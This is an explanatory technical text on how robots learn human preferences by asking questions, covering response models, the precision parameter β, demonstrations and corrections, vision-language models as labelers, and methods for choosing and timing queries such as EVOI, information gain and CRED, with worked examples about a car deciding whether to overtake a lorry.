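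An answer can carry more than one bit if the question allows more than two choices. There are six ways to rank three trajectories, so a ranking can carry up to 2.6 bits, while picking the best of five carries at most 2.3. This fits a simulation result from Palan and colleagues, in which a robot that received rankings of three trajectories learned as well as one that was told the best of five.

People also need a way to say that they can't tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* imagines a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The paper adds an "About Equal" answer and changes the response model to include δ, the smallest difference that the person can perceive:

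P(expert picks a₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + β(Q(a₂) − Q(a₁))))

The probability of picking a₂ has the same form, and "About Equal" has the remaining probability. With the car's numbers, β = 4 and δ = 1, a hurried passenger picks overtaking with probability 0.73, "About Equal" with probability 0.22, and slowing down, the wrong answer, with probability 0.05. Without the "About Equal" option, the probability of picking slowing down was 0.12. In the paper's simulations, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

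A demonstration can give the robot far more information than an answer to a preference question. Ten steps with five possible actions at each allow almost ten million demonstrations, or about 23 bits, but the robot gains this much only if the person can carry out what they have in mind. In Palan and colleagues' study, many users struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. After five demonstrations, the robot often did not try to reach the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. One demonstration followed by 15 trajectory questions gave better results, and users preferred this system. But they did not rate it as significantly easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, or about 11 minutes in total.

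Demonstrations and questions can work well together if the demonstrations are good. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, one demonstration and ten questions taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. But on the reaching task, which is hard to demonstrate, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue against always starting with demonstrations. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person was reliable, but less informative when the person made many mistakes. A likely reason is that, for a comparison, the robot can choose two trajectories so different that even a careless person will usually pick the better one.

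Physical corrections take less skill than full demonstrations because the person only has to improve on the robot's planned motion. If someone pushes an arm away from the edge of a table, the robot can treat the push as a preference for the new motion over the planned one. A push may also change something the person did not mean to change, such as the angle of a full cup. An emergency stop provides similar evidence. Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the robot, and compare the total reward up to each moment.

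None of these inputs can adjust the weight of a feature that the robot does not have. The carsick passenger described earlier could supply the missing feature in a single sentence about sudden sideways movement. If she finds the feeling hard to describe, she could mark the unpleasant moments in recorded rides, and a network could learn to recognise them. The car could then calculate the new feature for every pair of options it has already shown her and apply Bayes' rule again to her old answers. Her choices to overtake sometimes and slow down at other times would then fit a single preference for smooth movement. To act on this preference, the car would still need a planner or policy that can use the new feature.

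### What an action question assumes

In their response model, Myers and colleagues assume that the expert compares long-run Q-values rather than how the next moment looks. This is reasonable for the car behind the lorry, because most adults have seen many cars overtake or drop back and can picture the next half-minute well enough to know which they prefer.

A robot arm is harder to judge. Suppose a cup has to move to the left, so the gripper must first go round to its right-hand side to push it. The robot asks whether the gripper should move left or right, and a person who knows the goal but has not thought about the pushing answers "left". Assume that moving right has a Q-value of 0.9 and moving left 0.5 when the goal is on the left, and the reverse when the goal is on the right. With β = 4 and two equally likely goals, this answer lowers the robot's belief in the correct goal from 0.50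 to 0.17. The person answered honestly and knew where the cup should go, but gave the direction for the cup, while the robot's model treats the answer as a comparison of the gripper's two moves.

Very brief actions make the expert's answers unreliable, even if the expert judges Q-values perfectly. If an arm chooses a new movement ten times a second, one step in the wrong direction barely reduces the total reward, because the arm can reverse on the next step. If the two Q-values differ by 0.04 and β = 4, the response model gives the better action a probability of just 0.54. Ten such steps in a row might widen the gap to 0.4 and raise the probability to 0.83. Myers and colleagues let questions compare short sequences of actions, which should help.

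The researchers acknowledge that people may find it hard to compare the motions of an arm with many joints. They suggest showing the expert both actions in a simulator, and they plan to filter out questions that would still be hard to answer. Their experiments leave this difficulty largely untested. People in the user study answered questions only about driving, and a program with access to the goal answered the questions about pushing objects.

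A half-second simulation would show only the gripper moving left or right, so the expert could make the same mistake. A longer one has to include the robot's later actions, which depend on the goal the robot is trying to learn. One solution is to follow each action with the policy for the goal that action suits best, so that one clip ends with the cup on the left and the other with the cup on the right. The expert then needs to know only the goal. But this turns the action question into a trajectory question, and the expert may not have time to watch two clips when, for example, the robot is a car approaching a lorry.

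### How much to trust an answer

The precision β determines how much one answer changes the robot's belief. Suppose a hurried passenger misreads the question and picks slowing down. If the car uses β = 4, it assigns a 12% probability to a hurried passenger making this mistake, and its belief in "hurried" falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If it uses β = 10, that probability is less than 1%, and the belief falls to 0.007.

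At the next lorry, the road is climbing and has an empty lane for overtaking. A hurried passenger would much rather overtake than slow down, with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.1. A cautious passenger would be nearly indifferent, with Q-values of 0.75 for overtaking and 0.80 for slowing down.

| β used by the car | Belief in "hurried" after the mistake | Averaged Q-value of overtaking | Averaged Q-value of slowing down | Car's choice |
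|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.72 | Overtake |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Slow down |

Both cars assign a higher probability to the passenger being cautious than to her being in a hurry. The car with β = 4 still overtakes, because there is a realistic chance that she is in a hurry and would lose a lot by waiting. The car with β = 10 has almost ruled this out after one misread question. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, would reduce the error. With β = 10 and a 10% chance of a random answer, the probability that she is in a hurry would fall only to 0.06, and the two actions would have almost equal expected reward.

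A low β makes the car slow to learn. At β = 1, it needs four correct answers to become as confident as it would after one at β = 4. A low β may also stop the car from asking at all. Before any answers, the car expects asking to improve its next decision by 0.19 at β = 4 but only 0.06 at β = 1. If it interrupts only for benefits above 0.1, it would never ask a passenger it assumes to be that unreliable.

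In simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Their proofs help explain why. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the rewards that best explain the answers at any β. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. They therefore recommend erring on the low side. However, the robots in these tests always received five pieces of feedback. With a low β, a robot that decides for itself when to ask may interrupt more often or miss a question it should have asked.

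A better approach is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues do this by telling people which reward function to answer for and counting their mistakes. The car could ask its passenger to imagine being in a hurry, then ask her 20 practice questions. If the two options in each question differed by 0.5 in Q-value and she chose the one that suited a hurry 18 times, the best estimate of β would be about 4.4. If she got all 20 right, the formula would give no finite estimate, so a designer would need to set an upper limit. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, 20 pieces of practice feedback let the robot learn almost as well as if it knew the true β, and fitting β also helped with real people. A passenger may still answer practice questions more carefully than questions on the road.

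### When mistakes follow a pattern

A single β describes how often people make mistakes, but mistakes can also be systematic. A short-sighted person, for instance, gives too little weight to later consequences. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested robots that assumed a noisily rational person with β = 10 when the person actually behaved differently. Assuming the wrong model harmed learning much more than the differences between the patterns of behaviour themselves did. In one example, a simulated person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further off. The robot wrongly concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the better one.

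The person who told the gripper to move left made a similar mistake. A lower β would make the robot less confident in the wrong goal, but for any positive β the robot would still treat "left" as evidence that the cup belongs on the right. Calibration would show only that this person's answers to such questions are unreliable. To use what the person knows, the robot has to ask where the cup should go or show where each movement leads.

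Researchers will never have a perfect model of a person, so it matters how much a small error in the model can affect the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For robots with continuous actions, they proved that an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to a very large error in the learned reward. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the robot's data, which would be extremely unlikely in practice.

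They also proved a more reassuring result. If the probabilities of a person's actions change smoothly enough with the reward parameters, then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the actions distinguish between different rewards. If researchers halve the divergence, they halve the limit on the error. The condition rules out, for example, someone who comes to prefer chocolate to vanilla as its reward rises, then switches back as it rises further. In tests with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one with human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

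This result offers little protection when the model is badly wrong. In the cup example, the response model assigns a probability of 0.17 to an answer that a person unfamiliar with pushing might give almost every time. Hong and colleagues mention the same problem with human-controlled robot arms, where an operator who doesn't understand the controls or the arm's movements can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal.

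### Novice and experienced operators

Experience with robots mainly improves a person's knowledge of what actions lead to. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on 27 people who supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had intermediate experience and five were experienced. Each person watched four recorded runs in which the robot eventually got into difficulty, and could step in once per run by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next.

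Novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to recover. Experienced operators also guided the robot away from the source of the trouble, while others sometimes sent it back into the same narrow tunnel. The robot explored more after help from intermediate or experienced operators than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without help. The analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

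Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, although only 19 people gave ratings. If a robot had set β by asking people how sure they were, it would have given the novices' answers the most weight. The novices were weak at predicting what the robot would do, but we can't infer from that how well they could answer a question about their own goal.

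Most participants wanted the robot to ask explicitly for help. This preference was especially common among novices, but the effect of expertise was not statistically significant. With only five experienced operators, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Of the 27 participants, 25 said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. The robot never asked for help during the runs, so these questionnaire answers do not show how people would react to being asked repeatedly.

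Even one previous session can affect how users respond. Wilde and colleagues compared 21 new users with 10 who had used their system once before. New users who drew more traffic rules later accepted more alternative routes. Repeat users didn't show this pattern, and seemed to understand better what their rules would do. After the comparisons, the two groups' rules produced much more similar travel times, because showing people the consequences of their choices had made up for much of the difference in experience.

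### Models that answer in place of people

People are slow and expensive to ask, so researchers have begun asking vision-language models preference questions instead. A model receives a task description and two images or clips, and chooses the one that looks better. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses choices between pieces of robot trajectories to train a policy directly. It warns that models can hallucinate, which would add to the errors of a learned reward model. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks for ratings instead of comparisons and reports good results on several kinds of task, including handling objects with a real robot. *SPEAR* (2026) considers models that are costly to query and sometimes decline to answer, which makes them more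 like human experts.

A vision language model's answers can be much less consistent than a person's. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small models on pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and presented each pair in both orders. Their answers beat chance on most tasks. But on all four tasks from one benchmark, the models picked the second image at least 80% of the time. Each image appeared second once, so a consistent judge would have picked the second image exactly half the time. Ignoring the rare "no preference" answers, the models therefore contradicted themselves on at least 60% of the pairs. One of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so their accuracy on these tasks was at most about 70%.

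The paper's method uses the expert's answers as hints that guide learning without changing which policy is best. With this method, even labels close to random guesses did not make the robot perform worse than one that received only the basic task reward, whereas with an earlier method they did. A robot could also ask about every pair in both orders and discard contradictory answers, but this would double the number of queries.

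These models seem most useful for broad judgements about progress. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that their scores are too inconsistent from moment to moment to serve as a detailed reward, though they can help with coarse questions about what a scene means. A model can probably detect that a cup is closer to its target in one image than in another. The images do not show how heavy the cup is, how slippery the table is or how much force the gripper is using, so the model can only estimate these facts, which an experienced operator may know. It also has no local information, such as which corridor fills with people at noon, unless someone includes this in the description.

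The goal is a separate difficulty. In this work, a person usually writes it into the task description, and the model then judges how well the robot is doing at that task. A description such as "drive safely to the station" leaves open whether the passenger is hurried or cautious. The model can pick what most people would probably prefer, which may be a sensible starting belief, but the car still has to ask the passenger.

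## Choosing which question to ask

A car with five possible actions can pair them into ten different action questions. At any moment, most of these are useless, either because every kind of passenger would answer the same way or because the car would do the same thing whatever the answer. Researchers have proposed several scores for ranking questions. Myers and colleagues use the expected value of information (EVOI), which measures how much better the robot's next decision is likely to be if it asks first.

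### Calculating the expected value of information

The calculation starts from the best the robot can do without asking. It averages each action's Q-value over its belief, as it does when it acts, and takes the highest average:

V(belief) = max over actions a of Σ belief(ω) × Q(s, a; ω)

The robot then goes through the possible answers one at a time. For each answer, it uses the response model to find the probability of hearing it, updates a copy of its belief as if it had heard it, and works out V again with the new belief. EVOI is the average of these new values, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, minus the value now:

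EVOI(a₁, a₂) = P(answer a₁) × V(belief after a₁) + P(answer a₂) × V(belief after a₂) − V(belief now)

For the car behind the lorry, with β = 4 and no answers so far, the numbers are as follows.

| Situation | Probability | Belief in "hurried" | Averaged Q-value of overtaking | Averaged Q-value of slowing down | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | – | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
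| Passenger picks overtaking | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Passenger picks slowing down | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The average of 0.92 and 0.76 is 0.84, so the question has an EVOI of 0.84 − 0.65 = 0.19. If the car knew for certain which passenger it was carrying, it would get 1.0 half the time and 0.8 the other half, an average of 0.90. Perfect knowledge would therefore be worth 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, the most any question can be worth. One answer from a passenger who is right 88% of the time is worth about three-quarters of that.

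The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question can't be negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer. But this guarantee depends on the robot's model of how people respond. If a car's model overstates how reliable its passenger's answers are, the car may calculate a positive EVOI and then make a worse decision than it would have made without asking.

Suppose the passenger picks overtaking and the car could ask the same question again. If she repeats her answer, the car will overtake. If she gives the other answer, its belief returns to one half, where the two actions are equally good, so it can still overtake without losing anything. Neither answer would change what the car does, so the EVOI of asking again is zero, even though the car's probability that she is in a hurry is still only 88%. This may be why Myers and colleagues' car never asked the same question at two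 consecutive steps in their user study.

### An error in the published formula

The 2023 paper's formula for EVOI needs care when implemented, because Equation 3 and the derivation in Appendix A put the maximum over actions inside the average over tasks. As printed, the formula finds the best action for each task separately and averages the results, which gives the value of acting when the robot already knows ω.

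With the maximum in that position, every question has an EVOI of zero. Before the question, the car's value is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. After the answer "overtake" it is 0.88 × 1.0 + 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.98, and after "slow down" it is 0.12 × 1.0 + 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.82. These two values average 0.90, so the EVOI is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. The same is true for any numbers, because the beliefs after each answer, weighted by how likely the answers are, average out to the belief before the question. The average of any fixed quantity that depends only on ω therefore stays the same.

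The paper describes EVOI correctly in words, as the expected improvement in the expected Q-value of the action the robot takes. The robot has to choose that one action without knowing ω, so the maximum belongs outside the average. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) defines EVOI this way for systems that recommend products. It averages each option's value over the belief, chooses the best option, and then compares the resulting value before and after an answer.

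Myers and colleagues' robots interrupt with a question only when EVOI exceeds a positive threshold, so they would never have asked one if they had followed the printed formula exactly. They asked questions in every experiment, which suggests that the error is in the paper, not the program. This inference is based only on the published text, not the code.

The paper's shortcut for continuous actions needs the same correction. It takes the push that each task's policy proposes and uses that push's Q-value for the same task, which again puts the maximum inside the average. Scoring each proposed push under all the tasks, as suggested earlier for choosing a push, would avoid this. The robot needs to calculate these Q-values only once in each state. It can then reweight them for each question and answer and pick the push with the highest average.

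### Looking only one question ahead

Even the corrected EVOI is short-sighted. It still uses the averaged Q-values, which are optimistic, and it is too pessimistic about questions because it assumes that the robot will ask nothing more during the run. Myers and colleagues expect the two errors to partly offset each other, since a robot that can ask again later may do nearly as well as the optimistic Q-values predicted.

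The parcel robot described earlier had to choose between a certain reward of 0.7 at the front desk and driving on to the junction. At the desk, asking which room is right has an EVOI of zero, because the averaged Q-value of driving on is already 1.0 and no answer can raise it. At the junction, either turn has an average of 0.5. If the wrong room gives no reward and β = 4, the expert answers correctly 98% of the time, so the question has an EVOI of 0.48. The robot asks there and gets 0.98 on average, more than the 0.7 at the desk. But if the expert can answer only while the robot is at the desk, the EVOI of zero is wrong, because asking there would raise the true expected reward from 0.7 to 0.98.

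The errors do not cancel when the robot needs several answers to change its action. After the first answer, "overtake", repeating the question once has an EVOI of zero. If the car asked twice more and the passenger chose slowing down both times, the car's belief in "hurried" would fall to 0.12 and it would slow down. This outcome has a probability of about 0.105 if the answers are treated as independent, and the change of action would gain 0.38, so the two questions together are worth 0.04. A robot that values questions one at a time will never ask them, because the first has no value by itself.

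EVOI also ignores the benefit of an answer to later decisions. If the car is going to meet ten similar lorries, one answer at the first improves its expected reward by 0.19 at each of them, but EVOI includes only the improvement at the first. This is also because of the optimistic Q-values, which are calculated as if the car will handle the other nine lorries correctly anyway. Myers and colleagues used a discount of 0.8 for the networks in their driving experiments, so a reward's weight falls by a fifth with each further step into the future, to about 11% after ten steps. Rewards at the next lorry therefore have little weight in the car's training, even without any error in EVOI.

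Planning several questions ahead would fix these problems, but the robot would have to consider every sequence of questions, answers and actions. Ten questions with two answers each give 20 possibilities for one question and 8,000 for three in a row, not counting the actions in between. Myers and colleagues report that the simple version works well in their experiments and leave a theoretical analysis of the competing errors to later work.

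### Finding good candidates

The car can calculate the EVOI of all ten of its questions at every step, but an arm that can push in any direction has infinitely many possible pairs of pushes. Myers and colleagues draw a fixed number of pairs at random, calculate the EVOI of each, and consider only the best one. This is simple, but the robot can miss a good question. If one pair in twenty is useful, a sample of 20 pairs has a 64% chance of containing at least one useful pair, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 pairs. Useful pairs are likely to be rarer for arms with more joints.

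Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration is a quicker way to search. It starts from any set of options. For each option, the system works out what it would do if the person picked it, then replaces the option with that action. It repeats this until the set stops changing.

Suppose the car can also stay close behind the lorry, with a Q-value of 0.6 for either passenger, and query iteration starts with a poor question, whether to overtake or stay. If the passenger picks overtaking, the best action is to overtake. If she picks staying, she is probably cautious, and slowing down is better for a cautious passenger. Query iteration therefore replaces "stay" with "slow down", which raises the question's EVOI from 0.15 to 0.19. Another round leaves the question unchanged.

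In a test with 506 products, an exact search for the question with the highest EVOI took two weeks, while query iteration took 0.05 seconds. Depending on where it starts, query iteration can return a suboptimal question, but it is fast enough for a robot to run from many starting points.

Query iteration works because good questions and good recommendations are closely related. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if people answer without mistakes, the best set of options to recommend to a person who will pick one is also the question with the highest EVOI. If answers follow the response model used in this field, the best set to recommend is still close to the best question. A robot should therefore offer actions that would be worth carrying out, each suited to a different kind of person.

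Choosing the two actions with the highest averaged Q-values does not achieve this. If a car leans towards overtaking, its top two actions might be "overtake" and "overtake slightly faster", and the passenger's answer would reveal almost nothing about whether they wanted to overtake at all. Both rival methods in Myers and colleagues' driving simulation offer the top two actions as the options. Part of EVOI's advantage in that comparison may therefore come from offering better options rather than from asking at better moments.

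*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) treats the options as continuous quantities and gradually adjusts them to increase EVOI, instead of searching over a list. It also builds questions about options that specify only a few attributes. A robot could use such questions to ask about speed and smoothness, for example, without describing a complete movement.

### Volume removal and information gain

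Most earlier methods for robots score a question by how much it teaches the robot about ω, whether or not this affects a decision. Volume removal, the method behind the 2017 driving system of Sadigh and colleagues, favours questions that rule out many candidate reward functions. For a question with two options, the score comes to

volume removed = 1 − P(answer a₁)² − P(answer a₂)²

This score is highest, at 0.5, when the robot considers both answers equally likely. A robot learns nothing from an answer it could have predicted, but it may be unable to predict an answer either because it doesn't know what the person wants or because the person has no way to choose. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. In practice, the method avoided such pairs only because its search tended to get stuck on more useful ones first.

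Information gain separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and an outcome with a probability of 0.88 has 0.53:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if ω were known

The second term is large when the person would be guessing, so the score is highest for questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. For the car's first question, the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. For two identical clips, it is 1 − 1 = 0. After the passenger first answers "overtake", the car predicts the same answer with probability 0.79 if it repeats the question, so the gain from repeating it is 0.74 − 0.53 = 0.21 bits.

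| Question | Volume removed | Information gain | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake or slow down, asked first | 0.50 | 0.47 bits | 0.19 |
| The same question after the answer "overtake" | 0.33 | 0.21 bits | 0 |
| Two identical clips, before any answers | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 |

*Asking Easy Questions* compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users, and the robot learned faster with information gain on every task. In its user study, 15 people answered questions in two simulations and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm, with 15 questions from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every setting, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The two scores take similar amounts of computation, so there is little reason to use volume removal today.

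If the robot picks the most informative question from a finite list each time, without planning ahead, 23 questions are guaranteed to provide at least 90% as much information as the best possible sequence of ten. The example of the two repeated questions shows why EVOI has no such guarantee. Each has an EVOI of zero by itself, while information gain gives the first a positive score.

Information gain is therefore a good choice before deployment, when the robot does not know which decisions it will face. During a run, it can waste the expert's time. Asking a passenger's preferred following distance might provide a full bit of information, but if passengers with either preference would want the car to overtake the lorry ahead, the answer does not affect the current decision. EVOI suits questions during a run better because it is measured in the same units as the reward, so a designer can weigh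 it against the nuisance of interrupting the expert.

### Regret and information about the decision

Regret is the reward a robot loses by acting on the wrong reward function. If the car overtakes with a cautious passenger, the regret is 0.5. Wilde, Kulić and Smith introduced a maximum-regret criterion for choosing robot questions in 2020. A robot using it finds two plausible reward functions that would cause especially high regret if it mistook one for the other, and asks the person to choose between the behaviours that suit each function.

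*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes a stricter approach that uses no probabilities. The system keeps only the preferences still consistent with a person's answers. It chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, and asks the question that guarantees the smallest worst-case regret whatever the answer.

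Minimising worst-case regret can lead to a different choice from EVOI when a rare kind of person has a lot to lose. Suppose 99% of passengers are hurried and 1% have an injured neck, for which overtaking has a Q-value of −3.0 and slowing down 0.8. On average, overtaking is worth 0.96 and slowing down 0.50, so the car overtakes. If it asks first and the passenger answers "slow down", the passenger is probably a hurried one who answered by mistake, because hurried passengers do so 12% of the time and injured ones are rare. The chance that the passenger is injured rises only to about 8%, and overtaking still has the higher average, at 0.69 against 0.52. Neither answer would change what the car does, so EVOI is zero and the car does not ask. A car that minimises worst-case regret would slow down by default, because overtaking could lose 3.8 and slowing down only 0.5. It would ask because the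 answer might allow it to overtake.

Worst-case regret ignores how unlikely a preference is, so a long list of passengers with strange preferences can dominate the car's behaviour. Viappiani and Boutilier's regret-based version also does not directly allow for mistaken answers, so one misread question could permanently remove the true preference from the list. Regret is a better choice than EVOI when nobody can justify the starting probabilities, the possible losses are serious and the answers are reliable. A designer who trusts the probabilities can handle the injured passenger by correcting the rewards or asking about injuries directly.

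Information-directed reward learning lies between information gain and EVOI. The robot first finds the policies that could be best, given its belief, and then asks the question that is most informative about the difference in total reward between two of them. For example, a robot might be collecting food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know, with time to follow only one of two routes. Both routes pass a cherry and neither reaches a pear, but one leads to an apple and the other to some corn. Using information gain, the robot might ask about all four foods. Using information-directed reward learning, it would ask only about the apple and the corn, because nothing else affects the choice of route.

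Unlike EVOI, this method assigns value to a question that helps the robot towards a decision, even when a single answer could not reverse that decision. In the car example, the difference in Q-value between the two actions is either +0.5 or −0.5, depending only on the type of passenger. Repeating the question after "overtake" would therefore provide 0.21 bits about that difference, and the car could go on to collect the several answers it needs. The method therefore suits a robot that has a known task ahead and enough time for a series of questions. Its drawback for a single interruption is that bits do not measure how much the decision matters. If the two actions differed by 0.005 instead of 0.5, a sufficiently careful passenger could still provide nearly a full bit, but the car would gain almost nothing from it.

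### Inventing situations to ask about

A robot using any of these scores can only choose among the questions available, and its surroundings may not offer a good one. Suppose a delivery robot needs to know whether its user minds it crossing grass. If every street nearby is paved, none of the sensible routes crosses grass, so asking the user to compare them won't help. If one street on the shortest route were grass, the robot could learn about this preference by asking the user to choose between 100 metres over the grass and 150 metres on paving.

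*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot invent such situations. It represents the reward by weights on chosen features, and builds each question in two nested searches. The inner search draws many sets of weights from the robot's belief, keeps those that differ most from each other, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest. Each option is therefore good behaviour under some possible reward, as in query iteration.

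CRED's outer search changes the environment. Depending on the task, it can change the wind, the positions of objects on a table or the surfaces of roads. For each set of conditions it tries, it runs the inner search and records how informative the best question was. A Gaussian process uses these results to predict how informative the best question would be under other conditions. The outer search then tries conditions where the prediction is high or very uncertain.

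Tung and colleagues tested CRED on ten simulated users in each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. They measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards, where 1 is perfect. CRED reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the streets. It passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and ten for the table, but learned more slowly in the street network, which had several surfaces to tell apart. A method that generated trajectories from the average of its belief, with some random exploration, levelled off at about 0.6 and ran out of informative questions after about eight.

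Removing either the invented environments or the rival rewards made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was usually worse than searching for them. In navigation, though, random routes in random environments did well in simulation, partly because the routes did not have to reach the goal and so covered a wider range of features. People found such routes harder to interpret.

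In the user study, 25 participants answered six questions per method for the table and the streets. The table below gives the median correlations between the rewards the robot learned and the intended ones.

| Method | Table | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Average of the belief, with exploration | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED, and gave it a median of 6 out of 7 for ease of choosing, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the others. All the differences in accuracy were statistically significant except between CRED and random trajectories on the table task. However, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, and compared the results with exact weights that the researchers had set. The study shows that CRED can recover an assigned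 preference from six answers, but people with their own, less definite wishes may answer less consistently.

CRED needs a lot of computation because it must plan new trajectories for each environment it tries. In the lander task, these trajectories come from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating environments in parallel, but the method still looks more useful before a journey or during a quiet stretch of road than in the seconds before overtaking. A car could ask about an imaginary icy road while parked, keep what it learns about its passenger, and later use EVOI to decide whether to ask another question about the lorry in front.

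### Learning a reward that transfers

EVOI assigns no value to learning about situations that the robot does not expect to meet. The robot therefore asks fewer questions, but what it learns may not carry over to new surroundings. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, instead study how to learn a reward function that correctly predicts a person's preference between any two trajectories, including those the robot would never choose. They call such a reward function compatible. A robot that knew it could work out new behaviour in new surroundings.

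Learning a reward from preference questions takes a great many questions when the robot starts with no assumptions about how rewards in different situations are related. A small world with ten states and five actions has 50 state-action combinations. Even if the person never makes a mistake, a robot that fixes its list of questions in advance may need 1,225 of them for each time step, one for every pair of combinations. A robot that uses earlier answers to choose later questions only has to sort the 50 combinations, which takes about 280 comparisons. If the robot instead had to pick one task from a library of 100, seven perfect answers could be enough.

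Drago and colleagues prove that if the robot stops with even one necessary question unasked, there is some environment in which the reward it learns could be wrong by the full range of possible rewards. For instance, if no answer shows whether swerving or braking is better, reward functions that strongly favour swerving and ones that strongly favour braking fit the evidence equally well. In practice, designers avoid this by assuming more about the reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of a few features, and accept the risk that the assumption is false.

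When people do make mistakes, the researchers reach a surprising conclusion about which options to compare. Under the usual response model, the proportion of times a person picks one option reveals the size of the gap in reward. Ideally, the robot would rank all the combinations by reward and compare each one with the next, which takes 49 different questions for 50 combinations. It would then repeat each question until it had a good estimate of the proportion. The number of repetitions needed depends on the most one-sided comparison in the set, through

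V = smallest value of p × (1 − p) among the questions

where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. The upper limit on the number of answers grows as 1/V². A question with p = 0.5 has p × (1 − p) = 0.25, while one with p = 0.98 has about 0.02, which raises the limit roughly 160-fold. The best questions for this purpose are therefore those in which the options are almost equally good.

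*Asking Easy Questions* recommends nearly the reverse, but the two papers use answers for different purposes. To find out whether a passenger is hurried or cautious, the car should ask a question that the two types will answer differently and with confidence. Measuring exactly how much better one option is than another requires a question on which the person sometimes wavers. Someone who picks an option 99 times in 100 and someone who picks it 999 times in 1,000 both plainly prefer it. Under the response model, the second person's reward gap is 50% larger, but telling the two people apart would take hundreds of answers.

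The robot can't identify nearly equal options in advance, so Drago and colleagues provide a procedure for finding them. The robot asks all the candidate questions in rounds and drops those that are very unlikely to belong in a good set. The number of answers needed may still grow with the fourth power of the number of combinations, so twice as many combinations could require 16 times as many answers. The procedure also assumes the robot can construct any trajectory it needs to show.

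Drago and colleagues suggest that the advantage of similar options may reveal a limitation of using the response model for this purpose. Their method works only if each repetition of a question is an independent test of the person's preference. But people remember their answers, and a passenger who has chosen once between two nearly identical ways to brake will probably give the same answer the next 20 times, if only to be consistent. The robot would then conclude that she sees a large difference between the two ways.

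## Deciding when to interrupt the expert

Even the best question may not be worth interrupting the expert for, so Myers and colleagues give the robot an asking threshold, c. At every step, the robot finds the question with the highest EVOI and asks it only if that EVOI exceeds c. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest averaged Q-value.

For the car behind the lorry, with β = 4, the EVOI depends only on the car's belief in "hurried". It peaks at 0.19 when the belief is 0.50 and falls linearly to zero at 0.12 and 0.88. The car therefore asks when its belief is within a range set by c.

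| Asking threshold c | Car asks while its belief in "hurried" is between |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 and 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 and 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 and 0.68 |
| 0.20 | Never asks |

With c = 0.05, the car stops asking after one answer. Its belief starts at 0.50, and the answer moves it to 0.88 or 0.12, both outside the range in which it asks. At the next lorry with the same Q-values, it acts without asking.

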